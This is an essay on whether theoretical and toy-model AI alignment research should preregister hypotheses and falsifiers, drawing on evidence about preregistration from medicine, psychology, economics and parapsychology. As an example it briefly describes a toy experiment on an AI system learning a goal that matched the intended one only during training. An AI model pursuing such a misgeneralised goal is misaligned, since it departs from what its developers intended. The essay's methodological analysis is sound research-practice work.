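# Should theoretical and toy-model alignment research preregister its predictions and falsifiers?

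## What preregistration is and what alignment researchers are being asked to register

AI alignment research tries to ensure that the objectives and behavior of highly capable AI systems stay compatible with human values. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that this has to hold in the worst case, under attack and in conditions unlike those of training. Some researchers now want the field to adopt preregistration, which medical journals made compulsory for clinical trials two decades ago and psychologists took up later. Researchers preregister a study by putting its hypotheses, methods and analyses into a dated record before they see the results. In a stricter version, they also name in advance the result that would refute their hypotheses.

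Preregistration is easiest to picture for a large experiment with a clear outcome. Much alignment research is different, and the question of whether to preregister is most acute for theoretical and toy-model work.

Theoretical work produces definitions, theorems, conjectures and conceptual arguments. The Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that began inviting submissions in 2026, asks for claims that would still matter with any particular model, dataset or benchmark removed. Its examples include impossibility results and a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has taken a theoretical approach to getting a model to report what it knows. Its researchers consider an algorithm and look for any plausible story about how it eventually fails. If they find one, they can discard the algorithm without running it. ARC accepts that this method may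 miss strategies that depend on the structure of realistic models, because it lets researchers get through many ideas quickly. Other theoretical claims have empirical consequences. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds, roughly, that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. Gao argues that if this is true at relevant scales, large language models would learn faithful models of human values, and that if it is false, researchers can drop a whole class of approaches.

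Toy-model work trains small networks or builds artificial environments that may show something about larger systems. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a transformer (the network design behind current language models) with four layers and 11.5 million parameters, and tracked how well it followed one grammatical rule during training. Given the words "Sue cried because", for example, the model had to rate "she" as more likely than "he". Its score on held-out items was 0.94 by step 925 but close to zero by step 3,500, although the training data still contained evidence for the rule. Li and Sreedhar study how language models learn and forget and do not present the work as alignment research, but they use the same method as toy-model alignment research.

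### One experiment, five records

Suppose a researcher trains a two-layer transformer on short lists of numbers. In the training lists, the largest number always comes last, so "give the last number" and "give the largest number" both produce the right answer. In the test lists, the largest number is not always last, so the two rules can be told apart. The researcher expects the network to have learned the rule about position because it is simpler to compute. This is a small version of a real alignment worry, that a system may learn a goal that only matched the intended one during training.

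A plain preregistration of this experiment might fill one page. It gives the date, the hypothesis, the design (twenty networks, each from its own random seed, and a thousand test lists) and the comparison the researcher will make. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Practical routes to preregistration*, require the record to be timestamped and persistent, so that nobody can alter it without leaving a trace. The researcher may still depart from the plan, and good practice is to report and explain any change in the final paper.

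Several recent computing papers keep their preregistration in the authors' own repository. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), on networks of language models, uses "pre-registered" for a file with a timestamp and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and states that no third party holds the record. Unless someone else received the file or its hash at the time, such a record is weaker evidence than an entry in an outside registry, because authors can set the dates on their own files. Even an outside registry may not make the record public. Binney and colleagues point out that the Open Science Framework lets authors keep a registration private for up to four years, and that AsPredicted, a simpler service, lets them do so indefinitely.

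A pre-analysis plan, the form best known from economics, is longer and specifies how the researcher will analyze the data and draw a conclusion from it. For the number lists, it would specify the training step at which to measure each network, how to treat networks that never mastered the training lists, how to count an answer that fits neither rule, and which statistical test to use. It would also specify whether the unit of analysis is the answer or the network, because 20,000 answers from twenty networks are not 20,000 independent trials. Any of these choices could change the result, and a one-page preregistration may leave them all open.

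For a Registered Report, the researcher sends the introduction, methods and analysis plan to a journal before training anything. *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022) describes a two-stage review. In the first stage, reviewers judge the question and the rigour of the methods, and in this case they might ask for a wider network or a second pair of rules. If the journal then grants "in-principle acceptance", it commits to publishing the finished study whatever the outcome, even if the networks followed the largest number or neither rule. A Registered Report is the only one of the five records that binds anyone besides the author.

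A registered prediction is narrower, for example "At least sixteen of the twenty networks will give the last number on more than 80 percent of the test lists." If only fifteen networks do so, the prediction has failed, even though the trend is plain. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a machine-learning paper with its own table of preregistered predictions, has a sensible rule of reporting both the failed test and the size of the trend in such cases. If half of the networks never learn the training lists, the experiment has not tested the prediction. Li and Sreedhar handle this with validity gates, conditions set in advance that a measurement must meet before anyone scores the prediction. When a gate fails, they mark the prediction "unscoreable" and count it as neither a pass nor a failure.

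In a registered falsifier, the researcher states what result would make them give up the claim itself: "If most of the networks follow the largest number, I withdraw the claim that networks of this kind prefer the simpler rule." This threshold differs from the prediction's. If fourteen networks follow position, the prediction fails but the falsifier is not met, so the claim survives, though weakened. The researcher chooses how far apart the two thresholds are, and can set the falsifier where no plausible result would reach it. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), on detecting errors in matrix multiplication, adds the rule that researchers may use new data to falsify a prediction but not to rewrite it.

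### What a dated record guards against

P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, then reporting that one. With the number lists, a researcher could do this in minutes by measuring the networks at step 8,000 instead of step 10,000, dropping the ones that trained badly, or trying another learning rate. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, see the same thing in deep learning when researchers search over hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, until they get the result they want.

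HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known, happens at the writing stage. After finding that the networks follow the largest number, the researcher writes an introduction explaining why one should have expected them to rely on magnitude rather than position. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* calls this reasoning circular because the same data both suggest the hypothesis and test it. Bell and Kampman describe a machine-learning version in which researchers try several ideas against a benchmark and publish only the most promising.

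Hindsight bias and confirmation bias can lead authors to HARK without intending to, according to *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*. Even an author who ran a single analysis can have the problem that the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call the "garden of forking paths": if the data had looked different, the author would have made other, equally defensible choices.

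Both p-hacking and HARKing present exploratory research, which searches data for hypotheses, as confirmatory research, which tests predictions fixed beforehand. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* treats the two kinds of research as equally important to science. It attributes the harm to hiding whether the hypothesis came before the look at the data, because the usual significance tests assume that it did. Readers usually can't check this. A post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a researcher who reports every measure and insists that the first was the critical one all along. Readers have only the researcher's word for it, unless the researcher publicly announced that measure before the study. Psychologists disagree about the labels, as *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* shows. *From Plato to Aristotle* uses a finer division,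 in which an analysis is exploratory if no decision rule was fixed in advance and post hoc if the researchers formulated the tested statement only after seeing the result.

### From trial registries to machine learning

Binney and colleagues note that clinical trial registries were first meant to help clinicians and prospective participants find trials under way. But trials also needed a safeguard against bias. *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* cites a comparison of protocols with published reports for Danish trials that an ethics committee had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 62 percent of them, the researchers had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome, the measure that a trial names as its main test. The United States opened ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2000. According to *Surgical trials and trial registers*,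 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication in September 2004, for trials that began recruiting patients from 1 July 2005.

Psychologists followed in the 2010s, during what they came to call the replication crisis. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated a hundred published psychology studies, 36 percent of the replications gave significant results, compared with 97 percent of the originals. Christopher Chambers had already launched the Registered Report at the journal *Cortex* in 2013. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces a prototype of the format to the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, where Martin Johnson introduced it in the mid-1970s. By 2022 more than 300 journals offered Registered Reports, according to Henderson and Chambers.

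Machine learning researchers began discussing preregistration around 2020. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the main archive of language processing papers and found four that mentioned preregistration. They drafted questions for researchers to answer before an experiment, such as which parameter settings and data they will use, how they will split the data, and how they will test the hypothesis. They also urged journals in their field to offer Registered Reports. Bell and Kampman made a similar case for machine learning in general. They acknowledged that the outcome of a hyperparameter search is hard to predict, and suggested registering the search procedure instead.

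This led to little change in the rules. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, who favour a mandate, found in *Reproducibility* (2025) that AI research venues still did not require preregistration. Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) has since proposed a template for behavioural experiments on AI agents.

In a code of eight principles, Navaie tells alignment researchers to preregister their hypotheses and, separately, their analysis plans. Navaie's reasoning is that alignment research has to support claims that a system will not do something harmful, where a mistake could be irreversible. Navaie also coded ten alignment papers as a pilot and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt to break the result) of its central claim. This is thin evidence from one coder, and Navaie offers it only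 as indicative. It is also less relevant to theory, because the pilot covered training from human feedback, red-teaming, interpretability and robustness, but not pure theory. The scoring rubric is less strict than the principles, since a paper can earn the top mark for registered hypotheses without registering anything if it releases enough code and data for others to scrutinise.

Others in the field have been hesitant about the idea. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an undated forum post, describes a registry tied to a journal that would guarantee publication, but concludes that the costs and the odds of success make it a poor idea overall. After *An alignment journal coming soon* announced the Alignment Journal in 2026, a reader asked whether the journal would accept papers based on their experimental setup instead of their results. Jess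 Riedel, one of the managing editors, expected foundational work to suffer less from publication bias than psychology or economics does, and said that the exercise would be "more like pre-registering numerical math papers". Riedel later granted that selective reporting is a real problem, but thought that requiring preregistration would be very cumbersome for exploratory science.

### The argument for adoption

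The case for registering theoretical and toy-model research requires four premises to be true, and the following sections test them. The premises could all hold for one kind of research and fail for the other.

First, the research must contain enough hidden flexibility to produce false findings. Vaccaro ties that danger to the combination of how easy it is to run one more configuration and how many defensible choices the experimenter has. Studies of people allow many choices, but every extra run is expensive. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are easy to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave fewer choices. In much toy-model work, the experimenter designs the task, the network and the metric, and can retrain in minutes, so there are many choices and reruns are easy. A theorem's proof holds or fails regardless of what the author expected, so the flexibility would have to lie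 in the definitions and assumptions, or in what the author takes the theorem to mean for real systems.

The case for preregistration also requires that committing to a plan in advance reduces those false findings. It could do so by holding researchers to their plans or by letting readers see where researchers departed from them. Binney and colleagues emphasize readers, who can use the record to judge a test's severity, meaning how likely it was to expose the claim as false if the claim was false. This requires someone to read the record, and Binney and colleagues add that few if any journals require editors or reviewers to check it.

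The benefit must also carry over to work that is quick, exploratory and simulated. Short runs make it easier both to fake a preregistration and to check a result. A clinical trial is hard to run in secret and register afterwards, but the number-list experiment takes an afternoon, so a researcher could run it, look at the outcome and then file the "prediction". Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that no registry can stop a determined cheat from doing this. However, a sceptic can take the code for a toy model and retrain the networks on fresh seeds, whereas few readers of a drug trial could repeat it.

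Finally, the benefits of preregistration must outweigh its drawbacks and exceed those of the alternatives. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite evidence that it can make projects longer and more stressful, although the researchers concerned recommend it on the whole. The main alternative is multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. As Bell and Kampman observe, a preregistered study follows only one combination, so it cannot show whether another would have reversed the conclusion. In studies of people, a multiverse usually covers only the analysis, because researchers cannot recruit the participants again for each variant of the design. Toy-model researchers can often retrain the network under each variant, so multiverse analysis is a stronger alternative to preregistration here than it was in medicine or psychology.

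## Whether preregistration reduced false positives in other fields

Medicine, psychology and economics have used preregistration long enough for researchers to compare preregistered studies with others, but the comparisons disagree. Mellor and colleagues write in an editorial on preregistration templates that "Preregistration seems to work", while Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, reviews much of the same research and finds it conflicting. The conflict comes partly from what the studies measure. Counting false positives requires knowing which hypotheses are true, so most researchers instead count positive results, meaning results that support the hypothesis, usually by reaching statistical significance.

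### What a fall in positive results can mean

The share of positive results in a field depends on three quantities. The prior probability, π, is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Power, w, is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. The false-positive rate, α, is the chance that a study reports an effect that does not exist. By convention α should be 5 percent, but p-hacking raises it. If researchers publish everything, the share of results that are positive is

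P = πw + (1 − π)α

and the share of those positive results that are false is

F = (1 − π)α / P

Advocates of preregistration want to lower F by bringing α back to 5 percent. Most studies measure P, which can fall for other reasons. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, half of them true, with 80 percent power, and flexible analysis has raised the real false-positive rate to 30 percent. The table shows this starting point and two ways it could change.

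| | True hypotheses | False-positive rate | True positives | False positives | Positive results (P) | Positives that are false (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 30% | 400 | 150 | 55% | 27% |
| Preregistration stops the p-hacking | 500 | 5% | 400 | 25 | 42.5% | 6% |
| Researchers test riskier hypotheses | 250 | 30% | 200 | 225 | 42.5% | 53% |

The share of positive results would fall from 55 to 42.5 percent whichever change took place. But if researchers have only become bolder, they are p-hacking as much as before, and more than half of their positive results are false. This could easily happen, because people may be more willing to preregister when they are unsure of the answer or are trying to replicate a finding they doubt.

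The share of published results that are positive also depends on which results journals print. When preregistration stops the p-hacking, the researchers have 425 positive results and 575 null ones. If journals print all the positive results but only 18 of the null ones, 96 percent of the published results will be positive. Printing the other null results would lower that figure to 42.5 percent and give readers a fairer picture of the evidence, but it would not prevent any false positives, so F would stay at 6 percent.

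Larger samples work in the opposite direction, raising power and therefore P. Preregistered studies with larger samples can thus produce fewer false positives without producing fewer positive results overall.

The formula does help to identify a literature with implausibly many positive results. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, point out that at 80 percent power, researchers would get null results a fifth of the time even if all their hypotheses were correct. Earlier work had found that more than 80 percent of sports science papers reported support for their hypothesis.

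### Counting positive results

One of the steepest drops in positive results comes from heart medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published in 2000 or later. Investigators registered all of the later trials on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

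Kaplan and Irvin also checked the later trials' other results. In 12 of the 25, the investigators reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half of these trials might have counted as successes, close to the 57 percent of the earlier period. Some other explanations for the drop look weak. Investigators used placebos as the comparison about equally often in both periods, and publication bias is an unlikely cause because nearly all trials of this size get published.

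Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design still cannot establish a cause. Registration and date coincide perfectly in their sample, and other things changed around 2000. Ordinary cardiac care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin also counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, but 18 of the 25 later trials on their list received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened. Many of these trials were probably registered after the work had begun.

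In psychology, the widest gap in positive results is between ordinary papers and Registered Reports, which journals accept before the results exist. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports with the first in each of 152 randomly sampled ordinary papers. The results were positive in 44 percent of the Registered Reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. If every result were reported honestly, 96 percent could be positive only if almost every hypothesis was true and the studies had at least 96 percent power. Registered Reports leave authors less room to p-hack, but they also stop editors from rejecting null results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, notes that the comparison cannot separate these two effects. In the worked example, unpublished null results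 produced a gap of this size without any p-hacking. Authors who choose the format may also be testing claims they have more reason to doubt.

Two other teams studied samples that combined Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) compared theirs with 900 psychology papers, ten drawn at random from each of 90 journals. According to Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, the positive rate was 64 percent for the preregistered work and 79 percent for the rest. The median effect sizes were 0.16 and 0.36, respectively. Smaller effects would be expected if preregistration curbs exaggeration, but Schäfer and Schwarz did not match the papers by subject, and effects may be smaller in the subfields where preregistration is common. Toth and colleagues (2021) used a closer comparison group, taken largely from the same journal issues, and found positive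 rates of 48 percent with preregistration and 66 percent without it.

*Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, compared 193 preregistered studies that had earned a badge or prize for preregistration, excluding Registered Reports, with a similar non-preregistered study for each. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69 percent for the preregistered studies and 68 percent for the others. Effect sizes were a little smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 against 0.36), but the difference was not significant. Their samples were clearly larger, averaging about 960 against 537.

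This comparison is not precise enough to show that ordinary preregistration does nothing. The 99 percent confidence interval for the positive rate among the preregistered studies runs from roughly 55 to 79 percent. The larger samples could have masked a fall in false positives, although adjusting for sample size did not reveal one. Results were also hard to count the same way in both groups. In the preregistered studies, the coders could look up the result for each registered hypothesis. In the others, they had to include nearly every test in the results section, and many of those tests were probably minor ones that the researchers had no reason to push toward a positive result. Including them would lower the comparison group's positive rate and could hide a real difference.

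Newer studies of mostly ordinary preregistration show modest differences between preregistered papers and others. Bennett and colleagues examined 2,006 articles published in 19 sports science journals in 2024. Among papers that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45 percent of the preregistered papers and 57 percent of the others. Eight of the journals required registration for clinical trials and none required it for all studies, so the preregistered group probably contains more trials, which may explain part of the difference.

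*Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research linking brain measures to psychological traits, reports a similar result. Of the 26 preregistered studies it covered, 21 (81 percent) reported at least one significant association, compared with 475 of the 489 others (97 percent). Sample sizes were about the same in both groups, so power is unlikely to explain the gap. But the gap depends on only five preregistered studies with null results, and it is easy for a paper to report at least one significant association.

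Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, is easier to interpret than any of these fields. If psychic abilities do not exist, then π is zero and the positive rate P equals the false-positive rate α. In that case, researchers cannot lower P by testing riskier hypotheses, because all the hypotheses are false.

Wiseman and Watt studied a registry that the University of Edinburgh's Koestler Parapsychology Unit has run since 2012. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study before accepting it. Registered studies with posted results tested 100 hypotheses and supported 16 of them. Unregistered studies from the same journals and years supported 95 of 204, or 46.6 percent. At least one hypothesis was supported in 33 percent of the registered experiments and 63 percent of the unregistered ones. Wiseman and Watt also cite the prototype Registered Reports that the *European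 Journal of Parapsychology* ran from 1976 to 1992, in which 8.4 percent of findings were significant, compared with 28.4 percent in other reports.

On the sceptic's assumption, the false-positive rate was about 47 percent without registration and 16 percent with it, which is still about three times the conventional 5 percent. Some of the remaining false positives may come from flaws that registration cannot fix, such as sensory cues that give away the answer. The unregistered group includes only published papers, so the absence of unpublished null results may have inflated its rate. The registered group is also missing results, because only 38 of 53 confirmatory studies had posted any. Watt, who co-founded the registry, and Wiseman call their findings indicative, since the people who registered may also have run more careful experiments.

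### The jump at the significance threshold

Another method largely avoids the problem of riskier hypotheses. Researchers convert each result into a z-score, which measures how far it lies from no effect. A z-score of 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level. If nobody is selecting results, there should be about as many just above 1.96 as just below it. Testing bolder hypotheses would shift the distribution towards zero but would not create a jump at 1.96. A jump suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance or left out results that fell short, although the method cannot distinguish between the two. It also misses p-hacking that moves a result well past the threshold.

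Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for such a jump in 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. Among trials registered after they had started, the density of primary outcomes was 54 percent higher just above the threshold than just below it. Among trials registered by their start date, primary outcomes showed no detectable jump. Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group. This fits the p-hacking explanation, since drug approval usually depends on the primary outcomes, which leaves less to gain from improving the others.

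Trials registered on time were also more likely to have other safeguards, such as blinding and independent data monitoring. The difference between the groups remained when Decker and Ottaviani adjusted for these safeguards, and also when they allowed for differences between sponsors, so their study is some of the better evidence for registration. Its main weakness is the sample, because only 9.5 percent of eligible trials reported an exact p-value for a primary outcome. These trials were larger and had more safeguards, so the results may not hold for the rest.

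Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, found no evidence that preregistration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias in economics. Articles that also had a pre-analysis plan showed fewer signs of either around the 5 percent significance threshold. The study covered 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised experiments, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these articles, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan.

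The null result for registration alone has several possible explanations. Brodeur and colleagues counted a study as preregistered if its researchers had registered it before the trial ended, so some may have seen early data before registering. Requiring registration before the trial started would have left only 29 articles. There was also little p-hacking to remove, because economists who run randomised experiments seem to do less of it than those who use other methods. The positive result for plans rests on only 44 articles. Brodeur and colleagues wrote their own plan after collecting the test statistics and describe their study as exploratory.

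The results of other studies are also mixed. Decker and Ottaviani cite Abrams, Libgober and List, who found no effect of registration in a random sample of economics experiments, and Fang, Gordon and Humphreys, who found no change in publication bias after medical journals began to require registration. Oostrom, however, found that registration reduced the bias towards sponsors in trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics.

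ClinicalTrials.gov entries are not much more detailed than those in economics and rarely include a full analysis plan, but they must name the primary outcomes. Trials in Decker and Ottaviani's sample reported an average of about two exact p-values for these outcomes, while the economics articles reported about 51 test statistics each. A short entry can therefore fix the most important choice in a drug trial but leave most choices in an economics paper open, which may be why brief registration appears to work better in medicine. Toy-model experiments are more like the economics papers in this respect.

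### What researchers do with their plans

Preregistration cannot restrain researchers if the plan is vague or if they ignore it, and both problems are common. In *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 100 preregistered meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier studies) published in 2021. They checked each plan for 23 decisions that could bias the result, and the median plan covered 13. Nearly all the plans named the outcomes of interest, but only 18 percent covered how to handle several effect sizes from one study, and only 9 percent gave the criteria for including a study in the quantitative analysis.

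Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues found that all 100 published meta-analyses they examined departed from their plans. The median number of deviations was nine, and the median number of undisclosed deviations was eight. They counted any decision that appeared in the paper but not in the plan as a deviation, so many of these may be gaps that the meta-analysts filled in later rather than changes to the plan. The distinction matters little to the reader, because in either case the meta-analysts could have made the decision after seeing the data.

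Individual experiments also often depart from their preregistrations. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 300 preregistrations with the resulting psychology papers and found inconsistencies in the variables, data collection, statistical models and criteria for drawing conclusions. Maziarz cites a finding that about half of preregistered psychology experiments failed to report all their registered hypotheses. In sports science, Bennett and colleagues found that 93 of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis (69 percent) had registered a different hypothesis or none. Readers cannot rule out that the hypotheses in those papers were written after the results were known (HARKing), yet all of the papers counted as preregistered when Bennett and colleagues compared rates of positive results.

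Medicine has used registration the longest, and registration has not eliminated these changes there either. Wiseman and Watt report that the published primary outcome differs from the registered one in about a third of registered clinical trials. That is lower than the 62 percent found in the Danish trials of 1994 and 1995, but the samples and methods differ too much to say that registration brought the figure down.

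Some deviations are harmless or even improve a study. Bennett and colleagues had planned to analyse four ranks of journal separately, but found too few articles in the lowest rank and merged it with the one above. They disclosed the change and put the original analysis in a supplement. Other choices are hard to plan for. Maziarz describes a study by Van Drimmelen and colleagues, who observed researchers running a preregistered clinical trial in the Netherlands. The trial's researchers made some decisions without considering any alternatives, so they could not have known to register them.

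The psychologist Daniël Lakens, whom Maziarz quotes, argues that it is too early to test whether preregistration reduces bias while so many plans are incomplete and deviations are so common. This is a reasonable defence of preregistration done well, but it is less helpful to a journal deciding whether to require preregistration. The journal would get preregistration as researchers practise it, which is what most of these comparisons measure.

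### A retracted test of replicability

Replication comes closer to measuring false positives than counting positive results does. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 55 percent replicated, meaning that the new study also gave a significant result in the same direction. Some of the other 45 percent may still be true, since a real effect can fail to replicate if it is much smaller than first reported. Judging preregistration by this measure would require a comparable replication rate for preregistered findings.

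"High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable", published by Protzko and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023, seemed to provide evidence that preregistration reduces false positives. UC Santa Barbara, whose researchers took part, announced that four laboratories had discovered and replicated 16 new findings over six years, using preregistration and large samples. In *the reforms are working*, the Center for Open Science contrasted the results with earlier replication projects, in which effects had shrunk to about half their original size. The center promotes preregistration, and its executive director co-wrote the paper.

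The journal retracted the paper in 2024, after a critique by Bak-Coleman and Devezer led to an investigation that lasted more than seven months. According to the retraction notice, which Jessica Hullman (2024) quotes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the authors had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test. They had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although they claimed in the paper that they had. They had also chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and reported both incompletely. Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation, looked for the preregistrations of the pilot studies mentioned in the paper and found only a handful.

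The retraction removes what had looked like strong evidence that preregistered findings replicate well, but it does not show that they fail to replicate. Even without the retraction, the study could not have shown whether preregistration improves replication, because all four laboratories were supposed to follow the same practices and there was no comparison group that didn't use them. A high replication rate might have come from the large samples or from the choice of effects to study.

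The episode led Hullman to doubt that much of the research in favour of open science can support its conclusions. The public record did help her and other critics check the paper's claims against the project's files, but only after publication. Two reviewers had already objected to the lack of detail about the pilot studies, and the journal published the paper anyway.

### Detail, enforcement and acceptance before results

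The gap in positive results tends to be larger where the commitment is stricter. It is 52 percentage points for Registered Reports in psychology and 31 for the reviewed registry in parapsychology. Where researchers mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistration, it is 15 to 18 points. For studies with mostly ordinary preregistration, it ranges from zero to 16 points. The pattern is only rough, because the fields and counting methods differ. Registered Reports would have a large gap even if they prevented no more p-hacking than ordinary preregistration, because they get null results published.

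The evidence that detail matters comes mainly from Brodeur and colleagues, who compared studies that had plans with studies that were only registered, in the same field and journals. They also found less p-hacking in preregistered studies that discussed statistical power or sample size. But economists who choose to write a detailed plan may already be more careful. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might disappear if journals made plans compulsory, because authors would have a reason to write plans just to satisfy the rule.

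Registration rules have often gone unenforced. The American Economic Association's journals have required registration for field experiments since January 2018, yet only 35 percent of the test statistics that Brodeur and colleagues took from those journals came from preregistered articles. In medicine, US law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for failing to report trial results, but Decker and Ottaviani found that regulators had issued only four notices of non-compliance by April 2023 and had fined no one. Only 43.5 percent of the trials in their sample had reported any results.

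The parapsychology registry is much stricter. Its administrators asked for revisions to almost every submission, and researchers cannot change or withdraw a plan once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries reduce questionable practices only when they involve substantial scrutiny and transparency. The drug trials suggest that a registry does not have to be quite so rigid. Investigators can amend a ClinicalTrials.gov entry at any time, but earlier versions stay public, and Decker and Ottaviani still found no jump among trials registered on time.

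Reviewers of a Registered Report enforce the plan they approved by checking the finished paper against it before publication. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, call the evidence for ordinary preregistration mixed and consider the evidence for Registered Reports much clearer. They cite Scheel and colleagues' count and another by Allen and Mehler, who found positive results in about half of Registered Reports, compared with 80 to 95 percent of ordinary papers. They also cite a study in which researchers rated Registered Reports as more rigorous than standard articles. None of this separates the effect of a binding plan from that of guaranteed publication, but a journal that adopts the format gets both.

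All of these comparisons are observational. Researchers chose whether to preregister, or worked in a period or field that required it, and those who volunteered may have been more careful or had less need of a positive result. Decker and Ottaviani say randomly assigning drug trials to preregister is not feasible, and that enforcement of the law has been too poor to create a natural experiment. Random assignment would be much easier for toy-model research. Workshop organisers could ask a random half of the teams to preregister, then retrain every team's networks on fresh seeds to see which findings held up. That would come much closer to measuring false positives than counting positive results does.

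## How sweeps and analysis choices produce false findings in toy-model experiments

Preregistration can only prevent false findings that come from choices researchers make after seeing results. How much it could help toy-model research depends on how often those choices lead to false conclusions in that field.

### How one analysis can mislead

Forking paths can mislead even a researcher who runs only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write such a test as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices about what to exclude, how to code the data and what to compare. Because φ depends on y, different data would have led to a different test, whereas preregistration makes φ a constant.

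Tests that nobody ran still count because a p-value depends on what the researcher would do if they repeated the experiment. It describes how often a result at least this extreme would turn up over many repetitions with no real effect. Suppose the researcher with the number lists plots the training curves, sees them level off at step 8,000 and measures the networks there. If the curves had looked different, the researcher might have chosen step 10,000. If the curves always happen to lead the researcher to the more favourable measurement, the false-positive rate can approach 10 percent, even though the researcher runs only one test per experiment.

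Researchers can produce false findings this way without intending to cheat. Gelman and Loken regret the spread of terms like "fishing" and "p-hacking" because researchers who know they ran only one analysis conclude that the problem doesn't apply to them. Broad hypotheses make the problem worse. For example, "networks prefer the simpler rule" could mean that more networks follow position or that they learn it sooner, and a researcher could honestly present either result as what the theory predicted.

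Gelman and Loken add that forking paths matter much less when real differences are large and measurements are precise. Some toy-model findings meet both conditions. For example, no choice of statistical test could have produced the collapse that Li and Sreedhar saw in their network's grammar score.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how often four common research choices produce false positives. They simulated 15,000 samples for each scenario, with no real effect and usually 20 observations per group, and counted the samples in which at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5 percent level. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for toy models.

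| Choice left open | False-positive rate | Toy-model equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | Use either of two metrics |
| Add ten observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | Train ten more seeds if the first batch falls short |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% | Adjust for network width, or look for an effect that differs by width |
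| Run three conditions and drop any one of them | 12.6% | Train on three datasets and leave one out |
| All four | 60.7% | |

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with 20 students. Using choices of this kind, they found that students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their birth dates, than students who heard another song (p = 0.040).

Checking the result after every new observation, or every newly trained network, is especially harmful. In simulations that started with 10 observations per group and stopped at 50, this practice alone produced false positives 22 percent of the time.

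Simmons and colleagues mostly proposed disclosure as the solution. Only one of their six rules for authors, on when to stop collecting data, requires a decision in advance. Most of the others require authors to report every measure and condition, and to show how the results change when they include the excluded data.

### The forks in a toy-model study

The number-list experiment involves at least eleven choices. The researcher first chooses the architecture (one layer or two), the task (lists of five numbers or twenty) and the data (whether the largest number always comes last in training or only 99 percent of the time). For training, they choose a learning rate, a strength of regularisation (which discourages overly complex solutions), a number of steps and a set of seeds. They then choose which checkpoint, or saved copy, of each network to test, a metric (such as the share of answers that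 fit the rule or the probability the network assigns to those answers), and a threshold at which a network counts as following the rule. Finally, they decide which runs count as failed. If each choice has just two defensible options, there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 specifications.

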